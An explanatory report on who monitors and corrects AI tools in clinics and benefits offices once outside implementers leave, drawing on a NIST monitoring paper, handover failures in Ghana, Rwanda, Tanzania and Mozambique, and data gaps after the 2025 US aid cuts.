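# Monitoring AI systems in public services after the deploying team has left

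## What is monitoring, and what leaves with the deploying team?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system and its effects on people after the system enters use. Public bodies often depend on outsiders for it. A firm, a charity or a donor-funded project installs an AI tool in a clinic or a benefits office, trains the staff, checks the results for a year or two and then moves on. The tool may keep producing triage advice or fraud scores every day for years after the people who counted its mistakes have left.

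The implementer is the outside group that installs the system and later leaves. The agency is the public body that uses the system and answers for its decisions; AI laws usually call it the deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops the AI system or supplies it under its own name. If a consultancy sets up another company's fraud-scoring software for a benefits office, the consultancy is the implementer and the software company is the provider. A telemedicine firm that brings its own chatbot into a country is both implementer and provider, so if it leaves, the agency loses both at once. Handover is the transfer of operation, knowledge, access and budget from the implementer to the agency. All four must be transferred, and a week of training and a folder of manuals transfer only some knowledge.

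Even before the deploying team leaves, no one has complete information about an AI system's use and effects. In *Safe beyond sale*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) separated three kinds of information: who uses a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm follows. They concluded that even developers, hosting companies and application providers hold only part of this. In a benefits office, a claimant knows that a payment has stopped, and an engineer with access to the logs could find out why. The deploying team is sometimes the only party in regular contact with both.

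### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. These are based on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, both carried out by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper counts any measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so measurements taken during a pilot in three clinics would count. The examples below are invented.

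| Category | Question | Example from a clinic or benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A nurse triages fifty randomly chosen past patients again and counts the urgent cases that the tool ranked as routine. |
| Operational | Is the service consistently available? | A clinic records the hours each week when the tool is down or too slow to use. |
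| Human factors | Do people understand the output and use it well? | A supervisor counts how often caseworkers overrule a fraud score, and whether they still do so on busy days. |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse the system? | A benefits office checks which accounts opened claimants' files and closes those of former contractors. |
| Compliance | Does the system meet the laws and rules that apply to it? | An officer checks that each refusal letter gives a reason and explains how to appeal. |
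| Large-scale impacts | What does the system do to people's lives more widely? | A ministry compares, district by district, how many eligible families the system turns away. |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they had mainly generative AI in mind. They also covered only the system and the components next to it, leaving out broader social indicators. That boundary is a bit narrow for a public service, because an agency often most needs to know about effects on people outside the system, such as a wrongly stopped pension.

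For an agency on its own, it matters more that the categories differ enormously in cost. Hosting services can typically chart uptime automatically. Counting wrong decisions requires ground truth, the right answer for each case as a qualified person would establish it. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of such data among the main barriers to functionality monitoring. For live cases, these answers tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. An agency that inherits a dashboard may therefore have little beyond operational monitoring. The uptime chart can show no outages for a month while drift, a change in the data or in what the data imply, makes the model less accurate.

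### From a fault to its repair

Measurement alone does not fix problems. At one of the NIST workshops, a participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another complained that it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Rao and colleagues left open the questions of who monitors and who fixes problems.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for suspected fraud. After someone redesigns the claim form, one field reaches the model blank, and the model gives blank fields a high fraud score. Seasonal workers, who used to fill in that field, start losing payments. There are six steps between the fault and its repair, and the implementer has usually been supplying something at each.

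1. A signal. The share of flagged claims jumps, or complaints rise. The implementer usually supplies the automatic alerts and the test data (past cases with known right answers), often on its own cloud account. If it closes the account, the alerts stop, and from the agency's side a lack of alerts looks exactly like a lack of faults.

2. Someone who sees it. During the project this is likely to be an analyst on the implementer's payroll, or reviewers whom it pays to check a sample of cases. Caseworkers may notice something odd too, but each of them sees only a small pile of claims. The analyst and the reviewers' fees both go when the project ends.

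3. A diagnosis. An engineer compares the logs from before and after the new form. This takes log access, permission to read personal data, and knowledge of how the software reads the form, which may exist only in the heads of the people who wrote it. It isn't easy for well-staffed teams either: participants in the NIST workshops described trouble with logging when the parts of a system run in different places.

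4. Authority to act. Someone has to be allowed to switch the flagging off, or to tell staff to ignore it. On paper the agency has had this authority from the first day. In practice the implementer may have exercised it, because its engineers held the administrator's password and its project lead could ring the director. After they leave, the agency can find itself with the authority and without the switch.

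5. A fix. An engineer corrects the way the form feeds the model, or the provider changes the model. The implementer has been supplying the engineers, the money for their time, and a named contact at the provider who answers messages. A general support address is a poor substitute for that contact.

6. Redress for those harmed. The office has to find every claimant whom the model wrongly flagged, tell them, and pay what it owes. The implementer's budget may never have covered this. But its servers may hold the only record of which score led to which decision, and without that record nobody can draw up the list of people to repay.

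Correction means fixing or stopping the system and providing redress for its past errors. If an office repairs its software but leaves last year's mistaken refusals in place, the correction is incomplete.

The steps depend on one another, so an agency that loses one can lose the whole sequence. Without access to the logs, even good engineers cannot investigate a complaint. If nobody has the authority to suspend the system, a fault can continue even when the logs document it well. Stein and Dunlop offer some support for this from healthcare, where they note that incident reporting works best when organisations couple it with standard corrective actions. They recommend that companies and public bodies using AI for high-stakes work make one senior person, with a support team, accountable for what happens after deployment.

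An organisation can follow that advice only if it has senior people to spare. Participants in the NIST workshops named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of hiring qualified staff and training existing staff. Rao and colleagues also cite an earlier judgement that many US federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. If that is right, a district health office in a poor country is unlikely to have more capacity.

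### How implementers leave

How much of this an agency can save depends a good deal on how the implementer goes.

A planned handover has a known date, which leaves time to move accounts, train successors and find a budget, but its terms may still be unsettled. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda, under which government developers receive its Claude models, training and credits (a prepaid allowance for using the models). George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, points out that the public announcement does not specify how the agreement deals with data handling, exit rights or the price of the service after the credits run out. She worries about dependence on a single supplier. The unspecified price also affects monitoring, because an agency has to pay to rerun a few hundred test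 cases through a commercial model.

When a contract lapses, the implementer still exists and still controls access to the system, but nobody has a clear duty to act. This happened in Ghana with a hospital records system called LHIMS, which is not AI but creates the same kind of dependence on the implementer. The government signed a $100 million contract with Lightwave in 2019 to connect 950 health facilities, and the contract expired on 31 December 2024 after two extensions (Citi Newsroom, 2025). In 2025 the system broke down and many hospitals, particularly in the Ashanti Region, went back to manual work.

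The two sides disagree about why. The health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, told reporters that the contract obliged Lightwave to hand the system over, and that hosting it on a cloud service in India limited the state's access, according to Citi News­room. In GhanaWeb's *LHIMS system disruption caused by vendor 'sabotage'* (2025), he also alleges that the company caused the disruption to escape clauses on data and full administrative access in a new maintenance agreement. Lightwave rejects this. In Class FM's *Lightwave E-Healthcare refutes Health Minister's claims over National E-Health System*, the company says it sent the ministry revisions to the draft, heard nothing back, and still had 211 facilities active on the platform. According to MyJoyOnline's *Hospitals return to manual records as LHIMS contract stalls*, the system's project manager, Eric Agyei, blamed the contract's expiry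 and an extension request that went unanswered until a new government came in.

Press statements cannot establish who caused the breakdown, but the minister and the project manager agree that the contract had expired and that hospitals kept relying on the system without one. The government's remedy was a state-owned replacement. In *GHIMS gives state ownership of Ghanaian medical records*, published by Ghana's Information Services Department, the minister says the first problem with the old system was that the state did not own the software.

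A sudden withdrawal of funds, like the US aid cuts of 2025, causes a different problem. The provider is still in business and the software may still run, but the people paid by the grant stop work on a date nobody planned for. Reviewers on monthly fees are likely to stop sooner than a server paid for a year in advance, so the system can keep producing output after people have stopped checking it.

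Finally, a provider can close. Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, ran a telemedicine service in which AI chatbots triaged patients and arranged appointments with remote doctors. It had a ten-year agreement with the government and reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities before it halted in September 2023. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), an interview study by James Humuza and colleagues, describes the halt as a pause for system redesign and attributes the end of the service to implementation problems, such as weak integration with health centres and service delays. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* and the technology-for-development site ICTworks instead attribute the closure to the parent company's collapse. ICTworks dates the winding down to the failure of a rescue deal in August 2023.

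The second explanation fits the timing better. Humuza's team did its interviews between October 2022 and January 2023, months before the deal fell through, so they can show what was hard about the service but hardly why it stopped when it did. The company also gave little warning. While its parent was in trouble, Babyl assured The EastAfrican, in *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, that it was still operating, with consultations from Monday to Saturday. By its own count, Babyl had 2.8 million users at the end of 2022. Anyone who later wanted to recheck the chatbot's advice to one of them would have needed records from a company in liquidation.

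### The programmes now under way

Telecare Aware reports that Babyl had a $2.2 million subsidy from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation announced that it would spend several hundred times as much on AI, at least $1 billion over two years, in a statement reprinted by allAfrica as *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). About 40% is for education, 40% for health care, and 10% each for agriculture and for shared resources such as datasets in neglected languages. Not all of this will reach public services in poor countries, since the total also covers drug discovery and tools for US classrooms. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow but does not think efficiencies from AI can make up for the billions that governments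 have cut from global health.

Horizon 1000 is the programme most relevant to what happens when a deploying team leaves. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), published in January, announces $50 million in funding, technology and technical support from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, with the aim of reaching 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028. The programme begins in Rwanda, the country that lost Babyl. GeekWire reported that the tools are meant to help health workers with intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, in line with national clinical guidelines. The money averages $50,000 a clinic, including some in the form of software and advice. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) also lists a foundation pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI "scaling hub" in Rwanda. The foundation has a separate four-year, $200 million partnership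 with Anthropic, and George notes that Anthropic's half consists of usage credits and technical support.

All of these commitments have an end date or a target year, and there is little public information about what happens afterwards. In its announcement, OpenAI promises "learning openly" and measuring success by what improves care, but does not say who will monitor the tools, or pay for monitoring, once the funding stops. The $1 billion announcement makes no provision for this either, and its breakdown of the money shows no separate share for monitoring. The closest it comes is a passage on giving doctors, teachers, farmers and developers the chance to learn how to evaluate AI tools. In the Associated Press report *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, Pollard (2026) observes that the foundation is focusing more on spreading the technology's benefits than on funding safeguards.

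The Gates Foundation seems to have the longer term in mind. In its *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman writes that progress depends on strengthening local capacity so that it endures, and on data systems that show whom a programme is still leaving behind. One of the foundation's directors told Reuters that governments' fear of being locked in to one supplier had shaped the partnership with Anthropic, whose language datasets are meant for open release. Open datasets would help an agency test a replacement model, but the agency would still need a reviewer and an engineer. The announcements of the $1 billion and of Horizon 1000 do not assign those jobs, though the agreements behind the programmes may.

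## What became of donor-funded information systems after planned handovers?

The AI programmes of 2026 are too recent to show how planned handovers turn out. But donors have paid for other information systems in poor countries for decades, such as reporting systems for health ministries, patient records and software that controls government spending. Typically, the agency receiving the system was supposed to take over the work and the bills after a few years. Researchers have followed some of these systems long enough to see what happened, or at least what was about to happen.

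### How often do they fail?

The best-known figures come from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester, who argues in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that most attempts to use information technology (IT) in the governments of developing countries fail totally or partially. The book chapter *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) gives his estimates and their definitions. Total failures, where the system was never put into use or was abandoned at once, make up 35%. Another 50% are partial failures, which missed major goals or had significant undesirable outcomes. The remaining 15% are successes, where most of the groups involved reached their major goals without such outcomes.

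Heeks attributes the failures to "design-reality gaps", the differences between what a design assumes about the place where the system will run and what is actually there. The larger the gap, the more likely the system is to fail. Heeks compares design and reality along seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems and structures, and other resources such as time and money. For example, the designers of a patient register might assume steady electricity, clerks who type in each visit the same day, and a district officer who can restore a damaged database. A clinic with daily power cuts and one nurse would differ widely from those assumptions on several dimensions.

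An implementer often closes the gap between a system's design and local conditions by providing extra resources, such as a generator, wages for two clerks and an engineer in the capital. The system then works as designed while the project lasts. When the implementer leaves, the gap returns, even though the code hasn't changed.

The idea is also rather broad. Mtebe and Kissaka, of the University of Dar es Salaam, used it to sort the literature on failed e-government projects and identified 18 causal factors and 181 root causes. With that many causes, one can find a gap behind almost any failure after the fact.

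The percentages are less reliable than the idea. They rest on survey data more than twenty years old, and they depend on who judged whether a project had met its goals. A University of Manchester paper describes another of Heeks's figures, that up to 80% of public-sector IT applications fail, as a "guesstimate", which seems fair. Verdicts also change with time. The University of Manchester briefing *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* classes the £12.4 billion IT programme of Britain's National Health Service as a partial failure, but adds that people may call it a success some years later. A more basic problem for studying handovers is that the three categories have no obvious place for a system that worked well for three years and stopped working when the donor left.

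The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the Bank's board, drew a random sample of 91 projects with an IT component in sectors such as health, education and public administration. Its 2011 report, *Capturing Technology for Development*, rates the IT components of the 66 projects in which IT was more than a minor extra. Of these components, 14% fully achieved their intended results or were likely to, 45% did so substantially, 29% partially, and 12% poorly or not at all. Components that supported services to the public did better (66% in the top two groups) than those meant to improve government administration (52%).

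World Bank IEG's combined 59% is much higher than Heeks's 15%, but the two are hard to compare because IEG judged each component against its own intended results, while Heeks also counts undesirable outcomes. More importantly, 82% of the projects IEG rated were still running. For most of them, the rating was a forecast made while the Bank's money and staff were still in place, so the 59% cannot be used as a survival rate.

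By July 2026 the World Bank had financed 171 government finance system projects in 87 countries and completed 146 of them, according to its summary page *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)*. The page gives the amount spent on the systems themselves, about $1.26 billion, but not the number still in use. An earlier study, *Financial Management Information Systems* (Dener, Watkins and Dorotinsky, 2011), covered 55 closed and 32 active projects from 1984 to 2010. It drew on the Bank's own project documents and evaluations, and on interviews with other specialists and the Bank staff who led the projects. These sources are better evidence of how a project went than of whether its system was still in use years later. *Lessons from reforming financial management information systems* (Hashim and Piatti-Fünfkirchen) calls the evidence on causes and effects in this field "thin".

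For its *World Development Report 2016*, the World Bank analysed 530 of its e-government projects in over 100 countries and found better outcomes where government institutions were stronger. The link holds after controlling for national income, according to a World Bank blog post. The Bank rated the projects itself, so the ratings may overstate their success, but generous ratings alone are less likely to explain the link. This is a problem for handovers because ministries with weak institutions also rely most on their implementers.

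### Software that only its developer could change

Case studies are better for seeing how a system decays. *The Challenges of Sustainability of Health Information Systems in Developing Countries* (Kimaro and Nhampossa, 2004) compares the national health reporting systems of Tanzania and Mozambique. It draws on fieldwork in the two ministries and several districts between 2000 and 2003, which included interviews, workshops, documents and an inspection of the software. Kimaro and Nhampossa both worked within HISP, an international project for health information systems, and were helping to design a new system, so they had some reason to find fault with the old software. However, much of their evidence of the faults in Tanzania comes from the ministry's own reports and other people's evaluations.

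In Tanzania a local firm built the system in Microsoft Access and delivered it in 2000 for use in all 20 regions. Donors paid the firm directly, apparently because they did not trust the ministry with the money. The ministry and the firm had no formal agreement on how to check that the software was complete, or on who would maintain it. The software was incomplete when delivered. Users could not add or edit data elements, or sort or validate the data, and some reports malfunctioned at random.

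Regional staff reported these faults to the ministry. The ministry had no money for repairs and could not attempt them itself because the firm controlled the source code. The firm regarded repairs as extra work and waited for somebody to pay. It fixed none of the errors that users had reported in June 2001. Ministry staff archived the reports, and the regions kept using the software. In 2002, two years after delivery, a review team recommended replacing it.

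Tanzania had a signal and people who saw it, which are the first two of the six steps from a fault to its repair. It had no way to get the fault fixed, because the donor had the money and the firm had the code, but no contract with the ministry obliged either of them to use what they had.

Mozambique's ministry had more control at first. A foreign expert developed its reporting system, SIS, inside the ministry, which computerised it in 1992. But he involved no local people, and when his contract expired and he went home, nobody at the ministry knew enough to maintain the software or develop it further. An agency can evidently have a developer working in-house for years and still end up in much the same position as one that never had the source code.

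### Salaries, running costs and paper records

Moucheraud, Schwitters and colleagues (2017), in *Sustainability of health information systems*, studied three systems originally supported by PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme. Malawi and Zambia had electronic patient records, and Zimbabwe had a database of health workers. Between July and November 2013, the team conducted 58 interviews with ministry employees, clinic and data staff, software developers and managers. All three systems still had donor funding, so the interviews are better evidence of fears and prospects than of outcomes. The team also chose systems that had reached national or nearly national scale, so the average project was probably in worse shape. Several of the researchers worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which channelled the funding. That might have made respondents more polite, though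 their answers were not especially flattering.

Nearly all of them worried about money. One said the government could not pay for the system if donors left, because it could not even afford its own salaries: "Without you people, we are done." Another asked how a country could justify a computer system when it could not pay for medicines. A health ministry that cannot fund both will probably choose the medicines.

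Governments had begun to contribute printer ink, some infrastructure and a new grade of IT officer. But organisations outside government ran all three systems and were still the first to respond to most faults, even in Malawi, where the software was open source, so anyone could legally read and change it. In two of the countries, the government had committed to taking over some technical support, but the money and skilled staff were not yet in place.

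Staffing is as hard to hand over as running costs. Kimaro and Nhampossa cite a Tanzanian report that the ministry's information unit had seven staff, three of them busy with studies, and that its head had left for a master's course overseas too suddenly to prepare a stand-in. In Mozambique, nobody had retrained users since 1992. The country's health minister complained in 2002 that officials received salary top-ups of unknown size from different donors and owed their loyalty to the donor. When a project that pays top-ups ends, officials may well keep their jobs, but they lose the top-up and with it their main reason to look after the project's system.

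Systems that work also need money for maintenance. In Malawi, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) evaluated a government finance system that spending units used for their daily business. Poor maintenance had left it with long-outdated software, too little capacity for the number of transactions, and security risks. The government then considered buying a new one, as Tanzania had with its health software and as Ghana later did with LHIMS. IEG warned that a replacement might take three or four years to get up to speed, that the country would lose much of the skill its staff had built up over a decade, and that nobody was likely to fix the old system's faults in the meantime. A donor can fund a replacement as a new project, whereas maintenance has to come out of an annual budget, so the replacement is probably more likely to get funded.

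In all three of the countries that Moucheraud and colleagues visited, clinic staff kept paper records alongside the electronic ones long after the software arrived. One respondent, who remembered an earlier version that "died a natural death for lack of funds", still required paper in case the new one crashed. This precaution is sensible, but it can help cause the failure it guards against. Nurses who have to enter everything twice get extra work from a system that was supposed to reduce it, and respondents reported that use waned where the benefits were not obvious. Going without paper is also risky. Twelve years before the US aid cuts of 2025, a respondent at a facility that had not kept up its paper records said that a sudden stop would be a disaster.

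### Data for somebody else's report

Some systems are fragile because the people who type in the data get little use out of it. In Mozambique, health units sent their figures upwards and seldom heard anything back. The country's SIS was meant to combine data from more than ten health programmes but combined only two, immunisation and mother-and-child health. The other programmes set up their own software with different donors, and the minister spoke of a "ministry of projects". These separate systems could not exchange information with SIS or each other.

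Under such an arrangement, demand for the data can end when the donor leaves. A programme technician who spoke to Moucheraud and colleagues worried that the electronic system would not be there if the programme stopped demanding its report. An agency might be better off without some of those reports, but the data entered for them may also be the only record of how patients are doing, and nobody inside the agency is in the habit of asking for it.

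In 2002 Mozambique tried to combine its data using SIMP, a spreadsheet system built by a second foreign expert. SIMP put figures from SIS into standard reports alongside data on finance, staff, infrastructure and disease surveillance. It did not validate the SIS data, although many bugs had been reported in SIS by then. Kimaro and Nhampossa object that SIMP tended to automate the existing faults. Presumably it also made them harder to spot, since a wrong number looks more convincing in a tidy national table than in a program known to be unreliable.

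### What lasted

The project behind Malawi's finance system also set up a human resources system, which has survived. World Bank IEG describes it as the backbone of civil service management. It includes a working control meant to prevent anyone from creating a post without authority. Officials frequently bypass this system too, so its success is modest. A likely reason it survived is that a government has to know whom it employs, whether or not a donor asks.

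Richer countries have done better, though not uniformly. *Adapting national data systems for donor transition* (Chikovani, Soselia and colleagues, 2024) examines health data systems in China and Georgia under programmes of two large international funders, Gavi (vaccines) and the Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria). It draws on documents, interviews with key informants and administrative data, organised using the "policy triangle", a standard framework covering a policy's context, content and process and the people and organisations involved.

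Some of the donor-supported systems in the two countries survived the transition and others did not. National regulations helped by specifying who had to collect which data and report it to whom. Investment in equipment and staff also helped, as did officials' use of the figures for their own planning and budgets. From these findings, Chikovani and colleagues derive five conditions for a lasting transition. First, the designers must understand the country and whose demand for information they are meeting. Second, clear rules of governance must give the country ownership. Third, the new system must fit in with the existing ones. Fourth, the costs must move to the domestic budget, and somebody must hold the government to its promise to pay. Fifth, there must be money for technology and skilled people at every level of the health system. They warn that neglecting any one of these conditions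 puts the transition at risk.

The list is plausible and closely matches the failures in Tanzania and Mozambique. But two countries, China and Georgia, are too few to show that all five conditions are necessary. Both are also upper-middle-income countries with more room in their budgets than Malawi has, and a poor ministry would struggle most with the fourth condition.

Uganda is a more encouraging case for poorer countries, although a health service survived there rather than software. Ssegujja (2023) and six colleagues interviewed 36 people in 2022 about a US-funded project to reduce maternal and newborn deaths in the Rwenzori region, whose main phase had ended about five years earlier. Services had largely continued. The government had moved midwives and other staff from the project's payroll to its own after bringing their salaries into line with public-service pay. New donors also helped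 sustain services, including a Belgian agency that provided a successor grant, so this was only partly a handover to the state. Data management fared less well, exceeding local capacity even though an implementing partner continued to provide remote support.

*Managing transitions from external assistance* compares Uganda, China, Georgia and Sri Lanka, and links 16 factors to services that lasted, including a clear and transparent transition process and the integration of the donor's programme into the national health system. Like the Rwenzori study, it mainly concerns the coverage of health services. This is typical of the field, as half of the 89 publications in the scoping review *The impacts of donor transitions on health systems in middle-income countries* concern HIV. Software is harder to sustain than a health service, which can continue with different staff and drugs supplied by others,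 because a few missing skills can leave nobody able to change the software.

### How much of this applies to AI?

None of these studies covered AI, but AI systems can decay for the same reasons. A benefits office that reaches a model through the provider's cloud service has even less control than the Tanzanian ministry, which had a copy of its program. The people who check an AI tool's answers need salaries, just as the data clerks did. A finance ministry that hesitates to pay for patient records is unlikely to be more willing to pay a doctor to review the previous month's AI advice.

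Users are less likely to notice faults in an AI system than in these older systems. Tanzania's software had faults its users could see, such as broken reports. A nurse who finds a records system slow or useless stops using it, and the drop in use is a warning. Studies of older systems can therefore treat continued use as the main sign of success. But an AI triage tool can be quick and pleasant to use even if it is wrong about one patient in ten, so staff have no reason to give it up. Continued use is much weaker evidence that an AI system is working well, and it causes harm if the tool has become inaccurate.

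Malawi's finance system is the nearest parallel in the older record. It came into use fairly quickly, its core modules worked, and offices across government relied on it every day. But officials frequently ignored its commitment controls, which are meant to stop offices from promising money they do not have. Some offices kept a separate register outside the system, and some produced the purchase order and the payment voucher at the same moment, too late for the control to prevent the commitment. Uptime data would not have revealed these practices or the major corruption scandal that followed, known as "cashgate", which World Bank IEG attributes to collusion and a breakdown of accountability rather than to a software failure.

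Even this parallel probably understates the problem. The officials who bypassed the controls knew they were doing so, and an auditor or a disgruntled colleague could in principle have found out from them. When a model misreads a blank field on a form, there may be nobody who knows about the error.

Donors and health workers mostly saw the duplicate paper records as waste, and for a records system they often were. Duplication is more useful with an AI tool, because a nurse's own note of how urgent a case seemed, written before she sees the tool's answer, gives the clinic something to compare that answer with. The note takes the same extra minutes that made staff resent the paper in 2013, so a clinic would be wise to ask for it on a small sample of patients and to set aside time for it.

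## What did the 2025 US aid cuts do to data and oversight?

In January 2025 the United States halted most of its foreign aid within days, without the time to prepare that a planned handover gives an agency. An executive order froze payments on 20 January, and a stop-work order on 24 January covered all foreign assistance projects, with few exceptions. The stop-work order applied to PEPFAR, an HIV programme that worked in 55 countries and was behind the patient records in Malawi and Zambia. On 28 January NPR (2025) reported that FHI 360, a large contractor, had received an email ordering it to "cease implementation immediately", and that PEPFAR's data systems had gone down the day before. Waivers soon allowed some HIV treatment to resume, but the government later dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID), one of the two main agencies that ran PEPFAR.

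The systems involved were patient records, reporting databases and surveys, not AI, but the order is probably the largest test so far of how a sudden departure affects monitoring. Countries lost software, staff and outside scrutiny, which recovered to very different degrees.

### Which clinics kept reporting?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026), which examines PEPFAR's data from 31,628 clinics and community sites over eight quarters, from October 2023 to September 2025. Most of the researchers work for amfAR, an AIDS research foundation with an interest in HIV funding, but they have published the data and the analysis.

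They sorted the sites by how steadily each one reported. Sites "with gaps" reported in July to September of both 2024 and 2025 but missed at least one other quarter. The table shows how many people, in millions, each group recorded as being on HIV treatment.

| Sites | Share of all sites | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every quarter | 71.5% | 15.63 | 15.63 | 15.27 | 15.68 |
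| With gaps | 16.7% | 4.28 | 3.29 | 0.16 | 4.03 |
| Stopped reporting in 2025 | 3.9% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.03 | No reports |
| New in 2025 | 3.1% | No reports | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All sites, including other groups | 100% | 20.36 | 19.05 | 15.52 | 20.08 |

The sites that stopped reporting had 441,822 people on treatment in the summer of 2024, and Honermann and colleagues could not determine what happened to them. Some may have died or stopped taking their medicine, while others may have moved to another clinic or stayed at the same one after it lost US support and left the database. The new sites do not seem to have replaced the old ones, because fewer than half of the 221 areas that lost a treatment site also gained one. In the areas that lost sites without gaining any, the number of people on treatment fell by 7%.

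The freeze should not be blamed for all 441,822, because their sites recorded fewer than 97,000 patients for October to December 2024, before the order. Many of these sites may already have been leaving the programme, or the order may have arrived before their staff had entered that quarter's figures, and the data fit both explanations.

The gaps need even more careful interpretation. South Africa accounts for 59.7% of the sites with gaps, largely because PEPFAR reports some of its results there once a year instead of every quarter. The number of South African sites reporting this way rose from 1,279 to 2,278 in a year. All other countries together have only about 2,100 sites with gaps, and some of those gaps date from before the freeze.

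### Zero or missing?

PEPFAR's data do not separate a true zero from a missing report. A clinic that tested nobody for HIV in the spring of 2025 would look the same in the database as one that tested 300 people but no longer had a clerk to enter the results. According to *From test result to surveillance record*, a review of malaria data in Africa, a blank can mean that nothing happened, the service was unavailable, nobody counted, or the facility did not report. Analysts will underestimate the disease if they read every blank as a zero, and they will make the reporting look worse than it is if they treat true zeros as missing.

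In early 2025, the number of people recorded as on treatment across all sites fell by 3.5 million from one quarter to the next. Sites with gaps in their reporting accounted for 88% of the fall. Their total dropped by 95% and then recovered. It is hardly plausible that nearly all their patients stopped treatment and returned by September, given that the number fell by only about 2% at sites that kept reporting. But the true fall at the sites with gaps was probably larger than 2%, since a clinic that lost its data clerk may well have lost nurses too.

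An early analysis shows how easily people can misread such data. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* uses national totals from a draft of the same dataset, which show a combined fall of 3.7 million people on treatment in 31 countries, about 2.9 million of them in South Africa. The post mentioned reporting weaknesses from the start, and a later clarification says the data likely suffer from underreporting, but the title still presents the missing reports as patients who lost access to treatment.

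Honermann and colleagues dealt with the problem by counting a site as reporting if it gave any figure in a quarter, and then comparing each group of sites with itself. This is sensible, but it works less well for sites that reported only some figures. In the summer of 2025, 57% of the sites with gaps gave no figure for patients returning to treatment, up from 20% a year earlier. Some of these sites may have stopped looking for these patients or stopped counting them.

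Missing reports are a much weaker explanation for the declines at sites that reported throughout. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, HIV tests at these sites fell by 6%, new diagnoses by 13% and new starts on treatment by 16%. The number of people on treatment rose by 0.3%, so an official who followed only that total would have noticed very little. The total reacts slowly, partly because when the freeze began, half of PEPFAR's patients had received six months of medicine at their latest visit.

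The same confusion can arise with an AI triage tool. If a district sends no reports of bad advice for a month, the advice may have been good, or the nurse who used to write the reports may have left. A form that requires staff to enter a zero when they have nothing to report would help, but someone has to design it while there are still staff to fill it in.

### Did Kenya lose access to its health systems?

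Two employees of Qhala, a firm that works on health AI, described the loss of software in far more dramatic terms. In *Africa's digital dependency crisis*, an opinion article in TechCabal, they write that Kenya "can no longer access its health data systems" after the cuts. The systems they name include KHIS, which collects national health statistics, and KenyaEMR, which holds patient records. The article gives no evidence for a complete loss of access, and the claim did not originate there.

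On 27 March 2025 a Kenyan newspaper, The Standard, alleged that the US had taken custody of critical health data. According to Kenyans.co.ke's *Data Protection Office Begins Probe* (2025), the newspaper also reported the withdrawal of up to 140 million shillings for maintaining the systems. The same article says Kenya's data commissioner opened an investigation the next day. The commissioner does not appear to have published a result. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025), dated 1 April, says that KHIS "has been down". A second UNAIDS update with the same title, dated three days later, mentions only "media reports" that the aggregate data were inaccessible.

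The health ministry said in a statement on 4 April that patient data were secure on its own servers and that the suspension of aid had not affected them. But Muchangi (2025) reports in *Duale wants health data moved to local servers* that organisations funded by USAID ran the servers behind most of the platforms, and that health officials had complained in March of losing "backend access". Analysts need this access to the underlying data to answer questions that the standard reports do not cover. Officials working on HIV told Muchangi that they still lacked full access to the systems USAID had supported.

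The ministry's denial is also hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. Its report of 10 March warned of "maintenance gaps and technology shortages" in KHIS, KenyaEMR and several other platforms. Devex reports that a ministry briefing of the same date went to the president and cabinet. In May the health minister, Aden Duale, called for locally managed systems and said that recent events had exposed weaknesses in the country's data infrastructure. allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts* describes this as a plan to move the data back to Kenya from servers in the US. That differs slightly from Muchangi's account, since a USAID-funded organisation could have run a server in Nairobi.

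Kenya very likely lost money for maintenance, and some officials probably lost access to underlying data for weeks or months. There is no good evidence that the government was locked out of everything. By December 2025, a senior health official, Ouma Oluga, was saying that the government stored all its registries itself (Njaaga, 2025, *Oluga*). That may well be true, but it does not establish who held the administrator accounts in March.

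Evidence from other countries also suggests that national systems did not generally collapse. KHIS runs on DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries use in more than 90 countries. The University of Oslo maintains it and coordinates the HISP network, the international project for which Kimaro and Nhampossa had worked. After the cuts, HISP asked its local groups about each country's system. DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) reports that all the national systems were still online and run by local staff, though with some disruption, but that DATIM, PEPFAR's own global HIV database, had "effectively been turned off overnight". The article also repeats the claim that Kenya's ministry had lost access to its electronic medical records, so even HISP did not think that every kind of system had survived intact.

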